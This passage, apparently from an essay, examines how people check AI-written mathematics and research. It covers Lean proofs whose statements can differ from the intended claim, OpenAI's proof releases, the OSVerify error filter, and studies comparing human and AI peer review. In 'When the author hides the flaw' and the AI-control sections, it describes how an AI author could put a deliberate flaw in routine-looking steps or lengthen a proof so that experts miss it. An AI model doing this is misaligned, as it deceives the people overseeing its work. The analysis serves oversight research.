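**Empty definitions.** Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which has been an open problem since the eighteenth century. If the code mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd", the theorem becomes trivial and the kernel will accept a one-line proof. The list of axioms will also look fine, because the mistake changes what the theorem means, not how the proof works. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a real case from the theory of gases and plasmas, in which Lean accepted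 a statement about a class of functions, but a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function.

Something similar happened on a larger scale when AI agents translated into Lean the proofs behind a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. The first audit of the whole project, described in *CompCert4Lean* (2026), found 1,091 propositions that the translation had reduced to "True", which needs no proof. The check that seemed to cover the whole project had compiled only its top file. The team repaired both problems. In the last round of review, 25 units still lacked an accepted result. The expert waived two of the planned final checks after a limited repair, so even with a proof checker, the project depended on one person's decision about how much review was enough.

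**A statement that differs from the claim.** The Kepler conjecture concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space, and Thomas Hales led a project that finished a formal proof of it in 2014. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a slip that another mathematician later noticed in Hales's treatment. The density of a packing within a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The intended claim needs one constant *c* that works for every packing, but the version Hales established lets *c* vary from packing to packing. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and the slip occurred even though the project was unusually careful.

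People who check whether a formal statement matches a claim also make mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) re-examined 54 formal statements that had compiled but been rejected by reviewers. It used Lean to prove four of them equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted for the same claim, so some of those verdicts were probably wrong. Others may have been right, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent even if they are about different things.

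In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem used in a major result about quantum computing. The team and an author of the original paper then read the main theorem and every definition it rests on, down to Lean's most basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and added assumptions. Checking every theorem this way is impractical for other projects. In *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026), people compared only the statements whose translation looked riskiest with the originals, so the paper does not estimate how many of its statements are faithful overall.

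### What mathematicians made of the proof

Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof was wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians' confidence in the proof came mainly from Lean. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University confirmed that the Lean code compiled and said there seemed to be a consensus on that basis.

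James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it taught mathematicians little as it stood but could advance the field after "some serious re-writing."

Machine checking therefore gave experts good grounds to believe a proof they could not readily judge by reading, which supports the reply to the ceiling claim. The proof may not be beyond them, since Gamburd presumes that people can still read the 166 pages, given time. He expects later proofs to be unreadable, because these systems are trained to produce proofs that pass the checker and get no credit for making them readable.

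The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that its rules would govern how the proof is evaluated and how credit is assigned. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the institute called this process deliberately unhurried. The rules require publication in an approved outlet followed by a waiting period, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

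Gusev and Bernal Neira described independent review as incomplete in late September, the latest date for which a status is available. Reviewers still had to confirm, among other things, that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. The first two papers on the construction by other researchers took it as given without checking it.

The proof covers the two official versions of the problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people mean the versions without a force when they talk about the Navier–Stokes problem, and those remain open. Lean can't be used to decide which version matters more.

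Credit is also in dispute. According to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI learned of progress he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made and then adopted the method they were using, but OpenAI denies this.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for their own proof, of a blowup in the simpler equations for a fluid without friction, and they too verified the result in Lean. Buckmaster told NPR that their rushed paper was not very well written either. At first nobody could explain the main ideas of the OpenAI proof, but Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained those of his and Alpöge's proof to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

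### A proof that people could read

In May 2026 another OpenAI result had a much easier reception. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He arranged the points in a grid so that the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0.

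On the day of the announcement, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shortened version of the proof, checked by people, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Their worked example gives an ε of about 6 × 10^−38, which is far too small to notice in any drawing, but any positive ε disproves the conjecture.

The nine mathematicians confirmed the result and wrote a full proof that fits in a few pages. Erdős's grid corresponds to one number system, which the model had replaced with a sequence of increasingly complicated ones. Will Sawin saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used several. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier papers that the model had not properly cited.

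OpenAI had shown people the proof in advance, so publication on the same day makes the checking look faster than it was. It asked Daniel Litt to check the argument because he knew the relevant number theory. Litt writes in Alon and colleagues that he soon convinced himself the argument was correct, then spent much of a weekend exploring variations.

Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument was short. He writes that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's. If she is right, the model's work was within the experts' reach rather than superhuman, but nobody had thought to attempt it, and the experts could judge it by reading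 it.

Wood also points out that the success doesn't show how often AI systems claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. The experts received one proof, which OpenAI already had reason to think correct. Their task was much easier than finding one valid proof among a thousand plausible but wrong ones. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce one.

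### Is judgement now the scarce resource?

Kallel and El Louadi wrote before the Navier–Stokes announcement, but their theory can be tested against it. They separate three questions: whether each step of a proof follows, whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. The kernel checks only the first. They argue that as this check becomes nearly effortless, the human work moves to the other two questions without shrinking, while the number of people able to do it stays the same.

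They express this as two rates. If a certified claim costs *g* to produce, the number a company can produce is its budget divided by *g*. If experts in a field have *H* hours a month to spare and auditing a statement takes *a* hours, they can audit *H*/*a* statements a month. If *H* is 40 and *a* is 20, they can audit two a month, however many arrive. This is the same limit as the review budget, except that experts are judging statements instead of reading code.

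Kallel and El Louadi argue that a program built to compare the statement with the question would need the question in formal terms, and somebody would then have to judge whether those terms were right. However many layers of checking people add, the last comparison is between something formal and an idea in someone's head.

They measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Because Lean checks the proofs, this rules out more than 99 percent of the places where a flaw could be hidden. But the statement files also contained 218 custom definitions in place of library versions that many people have examined. Certifying those definitions takes a specialist who also reads Lean. The project's records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no specialist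 had certified them.

Within a day, a critic claimed that one of the ten results, which was meant to refute a conjecture posed by the mathematician Alain Connes, failed to meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Others attacked the critique, which itself appeared to be machine-written. Four weeks later, the dispute was still unresolved, and some people had resorted to asking language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi blame the shortage of qualified readers.

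That is only part of the explanation. They say the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has confirmed that the construction meets the condition, and the critic can be right only if some definition is faulty. The dispute may have lasted partly because few of those involved understood what the check had established. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tries to reduce this kind of confusion by distinguishing the arguments people have reconstructed, the results they have accepted from earlier papers, and the questions that remain open.

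The effort an audit takes, *a*, can also fall. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, which spares the auditor most of the work. Where a project has to write its own definition, Lean can sometimes prove that it agrees with the library's. Their regress argument shows that a person has to make the final judgement somewhere, but one judgement about a library definition can serve thousands of theorems.

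The Navier–Stokes proof fits half of their theory. Deciding what it had proved was comparatively easy, because the Clay Institute had published the exact wording of the problem in 2000 and many people knew it well. There was no dispute like the one over Connes's problem. The ability to explain why the result is true and what else follows from it remained scarce. But most mathematicians seem to have accepted the proof before anyone had finished comparing the Lean statement with the official wording. If this becomes routine for less famous problems, which fewer people know well, a mismatch could go unnoticed for a long time.

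The unit distance disproof shows that explanation takes human work even without a formal proof. The nine authors spent their effort on shortening the argument, placing it among earlier results and assessing what mathematicians could learn from it. Thomas Bloom concludes in Alon and colleagues that it taught them a moderate amount. He says number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but the proof brought no powerful new geometric tools. The two cases differ in length, subject and fame as well as in how people checked them, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference is due to Lean.

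According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Tao similarly argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. OpenAI's response suggests the same shift. In September the company set up a group of independent mathematicians to advise on assessing and communicating new results, and in October it released 722 more AI-written manuscripts.

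Journals have faced a version of this problem before. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious, has a policy on computer-assisted proofs that goes back to its handling of Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture in the early 2000s. Referees check the human part of the argument in the traditional way. They don't have to check the computer's part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors.

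That division assumes that people wrote the explanation of why the computation proves the theorem. Referees would have no difficulty with a paper like the unit distance disproof, which Timothy Gowers writes in Alon and colleagues that he would have recommended to the *Annals* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. For the Navier–Stokes proof, AI wrote both the argument and the code. Referees could check the formal statement and rely on Lean for the rest, or they could wait for someone to turn the 166 pages into an argument that people can follow. Checking the statement and relying on Lean would establish that the theorem is true, but readers would learn little from the proof until someone rewrote it.

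### Where a proof checker can stand in for a reader

Mathematics suits this method because people can state the claim exactly and the rest is inference. The method also suits some software, such as compilers. A compiler's specification is that the translated program behaves as the original would, and a proof can cover every program the compiler might be given. Once a reviewer has checked the specification, they can rely on the kernel to check the proof that the code meets it, whoever wrote the code.

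She still has to get the specification right. Engineers could prove that the login code from the earlier example admits only people whose password matches an account. But if the specification omitted that accounts expire, the proof would still be valid and former employees could log in. In cryptography, one of OpenAI's August results is that a problem underlying some new encryption methods is hard to solve, but the formal statement uses its own definition of "hard". Kallel and El Louadi advise sending claims like that to a specialist before relying on the certificate.

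Most of the code that companies review has no specification this exact. People discover what they want from a program partly by using it, and writing down every requirement of a large system may take longer than reading the changes to it. A company could still write exact specifications for the small share of its code where one flaw would be dangerous, such as the 400 outputs in the earlier example. Its experts would then read a few pages of requirements carefully instead of rushing through thousands of lines of code.

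Proof checkers such as Lean cannot verify the conclusions of most research, because those conclusions do not follow from axioms. Whether a drug prevents heart attacks depends on what happened to the patients, and whether an experiment supports its conclusion depends on how well the measurements capture what they are meant to measure. Lean could confirm the algebra in a paper on a new AI training method, but it could not detect that test data had leaked into the training set or that the researchers had measured the wrong thing.

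## 722 AI-written mathematics papers and a filter for expert readers

Even in mathematics, people still have to judge many AI-written proofs by reading them. On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

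The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Checking one takes a person much longer. If the 42 percent holds for manuscripts too, about 420 of them have no formal proof. If a specialist needs 20 hours for each, checking them all once would take 8,400 hours, or more than four working years. Each manuscript also needs a specialist in its own field, since a number theorist can't stand in for an expert on operator algebras.

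Even finding the papers worth reading was hard. OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called even the list of abstracts overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

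Expert readers found some of the papers hard to judge from the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Neither man could tell from the writing whether the proofs were sound. If they are, both reactions were false alarms.

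The release may also have left fewer willing readers. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, had warned three weeks earlier that publishing AI-written solutions without checking them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto other researchers.

### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and update an obsolete citation.

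Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI says its internal audit found them, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. Both could be true if a reader's complaint prompted the audit. If OpenAI found the error unaided within a day of publication, it could presumably have found it before publishing.

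OpenAI promised to keep correcting the collection, and Infobae still counted three withdrawals on 29 November. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts at the start, 2.4 percent of the total. The share with something wrong may be higher, because nobody had read most of the collection closely by then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

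One error led to the withdrawal of three papers, which suggests starting with the manuscripts that others depend on. A reader who does this protects more results per hour than one who picks at random. Listing the dependencies doesn't require understanding the mathematics, so a program can do it.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Seeing how the model failed would help readers judge its finished manuscripts. A finished manuscript is good evidence of a valid proof if the model usually reported that it was stuck when it failed. But if it usually produced a confident but false proof, which OpenAI then had to weed out, readers have more reason to doubt the manuscripts that remain.

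### How OSVerify chooses what experts read

Nie and colleagues at Stanford built OSVerify to weed out invalid proofs when an AI system has written many candidates and few are valid. The filter is meant to save experts time without discarding a discovery. Accuracy alone would be a poor target for it, because if 1 percent of the candidates are valid, a filter that rejects everything is right 99 percent of the time but finds no valid proofs.

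Nie and colleagues instead fix the share of valid proofs they are willing to lose, for example 5 percent, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. They call this one-sided verification. OSVerify does it in four steps, all carried out by language models:

1. **Split the proof.** A model cuts the proof into two consecutive parts and cuts each of those in two again. With the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces to examine.
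2. **Propose errors.** For each piece, a model reads the entire proof but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the result.
3. **Judge each error.** A second component, the validator, receives the proof and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts becomes the error's score.
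4. **Reject or pass.** The proof takes the score of its worst proposed error, and OSVerify rejects it if that score reaches a threshold. Experts read the proofs that pass.

The third step is necessary because a proposer that tries to catch every error also lists many harmless slips and some errors that don't exist. Without a validator, OSVerify would also reject most valid proofs.

Splitting the work this way assumes that judging a named error is easier than judging a whole proof. To test this assumption, Nie and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen invalid proof as more suspicious than a randomly chosen valid one. A checker that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly scores 1.

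On research-level proofs, the model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged named errors. If its scores follow the bell curves used earlier for baggage screeners, its sensitivity *d* rose from about 0.7 to 1.8.

Nie and colleagues chose models too weak to solve such problems reliably, to imitate a checker faced with work beyond its ability. The strongest form of the ceiling claim implies an AUROC of 0.5 for such a checker, so even 0.68 counts against that claim, at least for errors that nobody tried to hide. The 0.90 comes from a different task. It measures how well the model judges an error once something has pointed it out, and it excludes the cases in which nothing did.

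### How much expert time it saves

The whole system's results include those cases. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5 percent of the valid ones. In voting, the same model judged the whole proof 16 times. For the last column, Nie and colleagues also trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors.

| Set of proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
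|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The earlier formula for reviews per true find converts these percentages into the number of proofs experts must read for each valid one. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 candidate proofs of research problems and 100 are valid. A filter that loses 5 percent of the valid proofs passes 95. Voting also passes 64.1 percent of the 9,900 invalid proofs, or about 6,350, so experts read about 68 proofs for each valid one. OSVerify passes 42 percent of the invalid proofs, or about 4,160, so experts read about 45 for each valid one.

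That saves a third of the experts' time but still leaves them with 44 invalid proofs for each valid one, so they also have to be very accurate. An expert who wrongly accepts only 5 percent of the invalid proofs would accept about two invalid proofs for every valid one. The filter would have to reject 99 percent of the invalid proofs to bring the load down to two reviews per valid proof.

The percentages in the table somewhat overstate how well OSVerify would do on new problems, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they then measured the result. In actual use, someone would have to set the threshold beforehand and might lose more than 5 percent of the valid proofs. OSVerify's advantage over voting should be less affected, because they chose the thresholds for voting the same way. OSVerify also did better than voting when both could use the same amount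 of computing.

### Errors in real papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 recent OpenAI preprints, each of which claims to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mathematical mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. OpenAI's own models had missed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

This is the best evidence so far that a filter can make experts more effective as well as less busy. An expert has much less work to do when a paper comes with a note saying that a particular step is wrong. By contrast, when an Information Age writer asked ChatGPT about the October release, it dismissed at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. A verdict like that gives an expert nothing to check unless it comes with the step where the proof fails.

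In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it. OSVerify also checked the work of an AI system that proved three open statements connected with the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics. Experts later confirmed those proofs. One of Nie's co-authors, Shurui Liu, also worked on these research papers, so they were not independent trials of the tool.

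None of the 11 preprints turned out to have a false main result. OSVerify's record on them shows that it can find mistakes worth correcting, but not how often it would find an error serious enough to invalidate a paper, like the sign error of 7 October.

### What the First Proof referees found

The research problems in the table come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own research. The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that proofs for such problems are hard to check without expert review. Scientific American reported that several solutions seemed credible at first but came under question almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers, and that experts needed days to vet the submissions properly. It added that originality is even harder to judge than correctness.

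For the second round, the project released the AI systems' attempts and expert referees' reports on them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned these into a test for AI checkers, with 16 proofs in which the referees had marked 24 errors. Their team includes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers.

The method gives an ordinary proof some of the structure of a formal one without translating it into Lean. A model rewrites the proof as a series of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in plain language. It then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of any earlier modules that module relies on. Another model collects the reported errors and decides which matter.

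One of their examples shows why this helps. An AI-written solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem proved that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. It later treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the earlier step only roughly and read on. The slip is much easier to see when the module has to state its premise in full.

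Barkallah and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of known errors that the checker finds, and *precision*, the share of its reported errors that match a known one. On the First Proof attempts, their method had higher recall at every level of precision than a model that simply read the whole proof. The result is coarse because there were only 24 errors, so each one changes recall by about four percentage points.

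They also tested the method on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. It again found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms. Some of those false alarms may be real errors, because the tests count a flaw as a false alarm if neither the author nor a referee noticed it. The tests use human referees as the standard, so they can't show that a checker is better than the referees.

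Barkallah and colleagues also ran the procedure several times and counted an error if any run reported it. More runs could only add reported errors, so recall tended to rise and precision to fall. On the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, pooling runs brought recall to about 90 percent, both for their method and for reading the whole proof. A developer who can tolerate false alarms could do the same, though more runs won't help once the only errors left are ones that no run finds.

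Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, examined which errors those might be. The test used 21 expert-judged proofs of First Proof problems, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. The two it missed contained false but rigorous-looking mathematics on topics where the model's knowledge was limited.

Sun then had an AI agent write out the full reasoning behind every step and cite a source for any outside theorem. The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs, including the two that had looked rigorous, but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those 3 relied on a convention that specialists take for granted and never write down. Because the sample had only 10 invalid proofs, the result is consistent with a true rejection rate as low as about 74 percent.

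### Is checking easier than making?

The first reply to the ceiling claim was that checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 and 97 do. The checker only has to examine one pair of numbers instead of searching through many.

Nie and colleagues give this argument for proofs. To solve a hard problem, a mathematician must search among possible approaches, most of which fail, whereas a reader starts with one complete attempt. If the argument is right, experts should be able to review the work of AI systems that are considerably better at mathematics than they are.

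The objection is that a multiplication can be checked in one place, while an error in a long proof could be in any of thousands. A reader can reject the proof as soon as she sees a false step, but if she has found nothing wrong, she does not know whether the proof is sound or she has yet to reach the flaw. She has to search for an unknown error, and the search gets longer as the proof does. Checking the proof is as easy as checking the multiplication only once someone has pointed out the error.

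Lean largely avoids the objection because its kernel can check every step without tiring. The objection still applies to a human expert reading 166 pages and to language models that read prose. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding by Luong and colleagues that Google's Gemini Deep Think solved enough problems for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but graded Olympiad proofs with only 50 percent accuracy. On those problems, checking proofs does not seem to have been easier for that system than writing them.

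The OSVerify results help separate the two parts of checking. The jump from 0.68 to 0.90 supports the argument for errors that have already been named. Much of the remaining difficulty lies in finding them. On Hard2Verify, training the validator did not improve the result, and Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer. In other words, the proposer had not named a serious error in most of the invalid proofs that still got through.

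The same limit seems to apply to the research problems. When a trained validator was allowed to reject 10 percent of valid proofs instead of 5, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose only from 62.3 to 62.7 percent. If the proposer had found the errors and the validator had given them borderline scores, the looser threshold should have caught many more.

This affects how much an AI assistant can raise a human expert's hit rate. Suppose the assistant names the real flaw in 60 percent of bad outputs, and the expert confirms a real flaw 90 percent of the time when it is named. If she finds nothing that the assistant missed, her hit rate is 54 percent. Perfect judgement would raise it only to 60 percent. To do better, either the assistant or the expert would have to find more of the flaws.

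### When the author hides the flaw

An author who wants a flaw to go unnoticed can make it harder to find. Suppose a proof has 500 steps and an expert has time to check 100 of them closely. If honest errors tend to occur in difficult steps, it makes sense to check those first, and perhaps half of all honest errors are in the 100 steps that look riskiest. A deliberate flaw is more likely to be in a step that looks routine, which the expert is less likely to check if she relies on her experience of where mistakes usually happen.

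She could choose her 100 steps at random, as the inspectors in the earlier models do, and have a 20 percent chance of including the flaw wherever it is. But the author also decides how long the proof is, and an AI system can easily lengthen it. If the proof has 1,000 steps, her chance falls to 10 percent.

Automatic searches handle long proofs better than people do. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof, about half of them to judge the proposed errors, but a developer can buy more computing much more easily than it can hire more specialists. A format such as Barkallah and colleagues' also makes long proofs less difficult to check, because each module stays short however long the proof becomes.

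Disguised errors are a more serious problem than long proofs. The two flawed proofs that passed the whole-proof check in Sun's test each looked rigorous and contained a false claim in an unfamiliar area. A saboteur would want a proof with those features, though as far as anyone knows neither was an attempt at sabotage. The step-by-step agent caught both by requiring support for every claim, but the same requirement is why it failed to verify three valid proofs.

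The invalid proofs in OSVerify, in Barkallah and colleagues' tests and in Sun's tests were honest errors, mostly failed attempts by AI systems that were trying to succeed. The measured detection rates therefore probably overstate how often deliberately hidden flaws would be caught, but these studies can't show by how much.

### Keeping rare good proofs and catching rare bad ones

OSVerify also addresses the opposite problem from the one a developer has in AI control. It is meant to keep the rare good proof when almost everything is bad, whereas a control filter has to send the rare bad output to an expert when almost everything is sound. Rejecting a valid proof is the more serious mistake for OSVerify, because an invalid one that gets through only wastes an expert's time, provided she recognises the error.

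In control, a bad output that gets past the filter is used without anyone reading it. Suppose a filter had the same error rates as OSVerify on First Proof, and a developer applied it to the 10,000 weekly outputs from the earlier example, one of which is bad. The developer sends everything the filter rejects to the experts. The filter would wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound outputs, or about 500, which is five times as many as the experts can read. It would also have a 42 percent chance of letting the bad one through.

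A developer would want to reverse the rule by capping the share of bad outputs the filter may miss at, say, 5 percent and then escalating as few sound ones as possible. OSVerify might not be able to meet that limit, because a proof in which the proposer finds no errors scores zero, and no threshold can catch it without rejecting every proof. The filter would need a proposer that finds something wrong with nearly every bad output, which would give the experts or the validator many more false alarms to check.

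The October release involved both problems. OpenAI first had to pick out the good proofs from its attempts at 4,000 problems. If Sutherland is right, most of the 722 manuscripts that mathematicians then saw were probably sound, and readers had to find the ones that were not. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, Infobae reports. Specialists could then have spent their reading time on what the formal statements mean, and waited for the other manuscripts to pass a stricter check.

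Researchers could also use the manuscripts with Lean proofs to run the missing test of hidden flaws. They could take a manuscript whose formal statement specialists have approved, check that its prose follows the formal proof, and alter a step of the prose so that the argument fails but still reads smoothly. They would know where the flaw was, and they could mix altered copies with untouched ones, which the experiments on code review did not do. Some readers would get the paper alone, and others would also get OSVerify's list of proposed errors. Researchers could then measure how much the list helps readers find deliberately hidden flaws and how many sound proofs it leads them to reject.

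## Scientists judging research that no program can check

Medical researchers ran a simpler test of this kind long before AI could write papers. Schroter and colleagues (2008) took three reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments to patients by chance, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They sent the reports to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each report, and on average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors.

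That is a hit rate of 29 to 33 percent, about the same as the 0.3 that earlier examples assumed for experts whose work had become hard to judge. But these reports were ordinary medical research. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the result as evidence that reviewers are poor at detecting faults they are supposed to check for.

Like repeated attempts at sabotage, nine errors give a reviewer more than one chance to catch something. If an author plants a single flaw, the reviewer has only a 29 percent chance of catching it.

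The reviewers also differed more than chance would explain. If they had all been equally good, the standard deviation of their scores would have been at most about 1.4 errors, but for the report with the lowest average it was 1.9. Some reviewers were probably better than others. Some may also have stopped listing problems once they found one fatal error and decided to reject the report, in which case the average understates how many errors reviewers could detect.

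Reviewers do no better at finding errors that nobody planted. They identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in one group of randomised trials, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four experiments with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no measurable effect on the quality of their reviews, though results varied widely between experiments. In the one experiment that recorded time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, with or without training.

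### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Planted errors show what reviewers miss, but not how often their criticisms are right. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published each paper's official reviews, and its pre-review manuscript was also available.

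The human criticisms came from the first round of official reviews, with at most three reviewers per paper. The AI criticisms came from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open a paper's supplementary files and code, and they could search the web, but Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' sites so they could not find the published version. Each agent could make at most five criticisms per paper.

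Each scientist assessed reviews of papers in their own subfield. They first judged whether a criticism was correct and clear. If it was, they judged how much it mattered. If it mattered at all, they judged whether the reviewer had supported it well enough. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The work took 469 hours, or less than ten minutes per criticism.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
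|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. In the last column, only GPT-5.2 beat the best human by more than chance would readily explain.

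The instructions may account for part of that lead. Kim and colleagues told the agents to raise only their most significant points, while the human reviewers could list everything they thought worth mentioning. Criticisms by the best human reviewers earned 544 ratings as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An editor who wants a short list of important problems might prefer the AI review, but the best human would find about twice as many real flaws.

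Reviewers of the same paper mostly noticed different things. An estimated 25.8 percent of one person's criticisms matched criticisms in another person's review, with an AI model doing the matching. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of a person's criticisms, and the three AI reviewers together raised 46.3 percent. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no person's, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these unmatched criticisms correct.

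This is encouraging for panels of human reviewers. AI reviewers repeated one another about six times as often as people did, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person does.

The scientists' written comments explain some of the differences. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers did not know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce its analysis, but the expert explained that the CERN laboratory keeps such material internal. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the models in an agricultural study explained only 5 to 36 percent of the variation in biodiversity. "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" the expert replied, adding that 36 percent was impressive.

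Another 37 comments concerned AI reviewers that wrongly reported something as missing from the paper. One AI reviewer wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias in its data, but the expert gave the line numbers of the correction.

Human reviewers also missed things, often in statistics and technical detail. GPT-5.2 found that a chemistry paper that claimed to control the three-dimensional form of its products had not reported how much of each form was produced. The expert agreed that this mattered and noted that none of the human reviewers had mentioned it.

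### Experts who disagree about what is wrong

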